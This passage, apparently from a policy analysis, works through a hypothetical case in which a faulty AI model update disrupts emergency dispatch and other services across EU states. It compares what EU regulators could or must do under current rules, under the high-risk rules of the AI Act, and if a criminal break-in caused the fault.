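The most harmful gap is probably step 5. If someone in EU-CyCLONe had called the AI Office on Monday afternoon, the Office could have called each provider of a model with systemic risk and asked whether it had released an update that morning. With perhaps 5 to 15 companies to call, this might have taken an hour or two. The provider could then have started work on the fault before the patient died. But an official who suspected a cyberattack would have no particular reason to call the AI Office.

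### A stops using software that B needs

A and B have the same faulty product but different alternatives, so both could be right to make different decisions. A's hospitals have enough dispatchers to take calls by telephone and record them on paper. B's hospitals do not, so they keep the software running between freezes and have a second person check each dispatch.

In December 2026 this is mainly a matter for the two governments. A's health ministry acts under national law, and its instruction applies only to hospitals in A. A's AI regulator could not easily have ordered a withdrawal itself, because no system yet counts as high-risk and a frozen dispatch screen does not obviously breach the rules that already apply.

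B can still lose the software, because the firm that makes it has just learned of a death and may decide, on its lawyers' advice, to switch it off everywhere. B has no EU-level procedure for objecting, since the decision would come from a company and not a regulator. B's hospitals would have to rely on their contracts, which are little help if the firm switches the software off within the hour.

EU-CyCLONe could help by comparing the two countries' experience. If A's technicians had found that the software gave wrong addresses before it froze, B would need to know that quickly. An IPCR roundtable could agree on a joint explanation for the public, for example that A has stopped using the product because it has a safe alternative, while B has added checks because it has no such alternative.

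A's simplest precaution would be to call B and the software firm before announcing its decision. The CSIRTs have a duty to inform other states of the incident, but that duty does not clearly extend to a health ministry's response.

### Ordering the provider to restore the earlier version

From Tuesday morning, the provider could end the software failures in all four countries at once by restoring the earlier version. It waits 28 hours because the update also fixed a security flaw, and its engineers want to be sure that reversing it will not expose every customer to attack. The Commission has three formal options for getting the provider to act sooner, but none is well suited to this case.

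- **Request a measure to reduce the risk.** Restoring the earlier version would be such a measure, but the AI Office would have to evaluate the model first.
- **Request a withdrawal.** The provider could comply by switching the model off instead of restoring the earlier version. If it refused, a fine would come weeks too late.
- **Order interim measures.** This could happen the same day. The European Commission's implementing regulation does not mention restoring an earlier version, but its list of possible measures seems to be open.

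Interim measures look the most promising, but they require a prima facie finding of an infringement. The Commission might argue that the provider had failed to assess and reduce systemic risks before releasing the update. On Tuesday the Commission would have evidence of the harm but probably none about the provider's testing. It could request the test records, but if it sent the request on Tuesday with a 24-hour deadline, the 24 hours would start only on Wednesday, and the provider restores the earlier version by noon that day.

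A clear emergency power would help if a provider refused to act or could not be reached. It is less clear that officials should have used one here, because they could not have judged within a few hours whether the security hole was more dangerous than the failing software. A hasty order might have replaced one emergency with another.

A compromise may also be possible without an order. The provider could offer the earlier version to the three software firms and leave its other customers on the new one. Officials could suggest this by telephone on Tuesday morning if someone had told them which products were failing and why.

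### The same failure with the high-risk rules in force

Now suppose the failure happens in 2028 and all three products are first sold that year. The table compares this version with the original and with a third, in which investigators confirm that criminals caused the failure in December 2026.

| Version | Required | Discretionary | Unprovided for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026, no attacker | 6 | 10 | 5 | 21 |
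| High-risk duties in force, no attacker | 11 | 10 | 2 | 23 |
| December 2026, confirmed attacker | 8 | 12 | 5 | 25 |

The high-risk rules would not cover all three products. The list of sensitive uses in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes systems for dispatching emergency services, so the ambulance software would normally count as high-risk. The grid software would count only if it were a safety component, which its maker could dispute. Customs clearance is not on the list, because the entries on border control concern people, not goods.

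The hospital in A would have to tell the ambulance software firm and A's AI regulator about the death. Under the draft guidance, which interprets the deadline as 24 hours, the regulator would know by 04:00 on Wednesday, possibly more than nine days before the model provider's report reached Brussels. The software firm would then have to send its own report.

These duties make steps 1 and 21 mandatory and add two more, the regulator's measures and its notice to the Commission. They do not guarantee that B is told directly, because the software firm reports to the state where the serious incident occurred, and so far only A has had a death.

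The rules also change the disagreement between A and B, though not entirely for the better. A's regulator could now order the firm to remove the risk even if the product complied with the Act. Under Osborne Clarke's text of Article 82, the firm must then correct every affected system it has supplied in the Union by the deadline A's regulator sets. An order that A wrote for its own hospitals could therefore affect software that B's hospitals still need.

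The firm could argue that a repair was enough in B, and the Commission would have to consult both governments and decide whether A's measure was justified. Step 10 would then be required. Article 82 sets no deadline for the decision, and the ordinary procedure for objections allows six months, but B's hospitals need an answer the same day. A's regulator could avoid most of the problem by ordering the firm to repair the software rather than withdraw it.

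The cyber networks would still have no instruction to ask the AI Office about the cause, and nobody would have clear power to make the model's provider restore the earlier version. National regulators could give orders to the software firm but not to the provider.

### The same failure with a confirmed attacker

In the third version, set again in December 2026, criminals have broken into the provider's systems and altered the update. The provider discovers this on Tuesday at 08:00.

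The Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would now apply, so the first report would be due on Sunday instead of the following Friday. If the damage in C was irreversible, the report would still be due on Thursday.

The software firms might also have to report under the Cyber Resilience Act, if the Act covers their products and the tampering affected the products' security. They would have 24 hours to warn a CSIRT and ENISA, and ENISA would alert EU-CyCLONe if necessary. A crisis network could therefore learn of the cause through mandatory reporting by Wednesday morning, which does not happen when the update is merely faulty.

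Governments could also ask the Cybersecurity Reserve and Europol for help. The Reserve's experts could check whether the attackers had entered the hospitals' own computers too, but their help would be of limited use because the original break-in was at a company in the United States. Europol could support national police forces. The count therefore rises by two required steps (the software firms' reports and ENISA's warning) and two discretionary ones (requests to the Reserve and to Europol).

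The Commission would have a better case for interim measures if the failure came from a break-in rather than an honest mistake in an update, because Article 55 requires providers to protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. A break-in would be stronger evidence of an infringement, though it would not prove that the protection was inadequate.

However, restoring the earlier version would be riskier. The attackers might have altered that version too, and engineers who replaced the model in a hurry could destroy traces that the police need. The provider might have to switch the model off while it checked. B's hospitals would then lose their dispatch software after all, and B would need extra dispatchers at short notice.

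An attack would probably bring ministers together sooner, but secrecy rules could keep the AI Office from learning what the cyber networks knew about the attackers.
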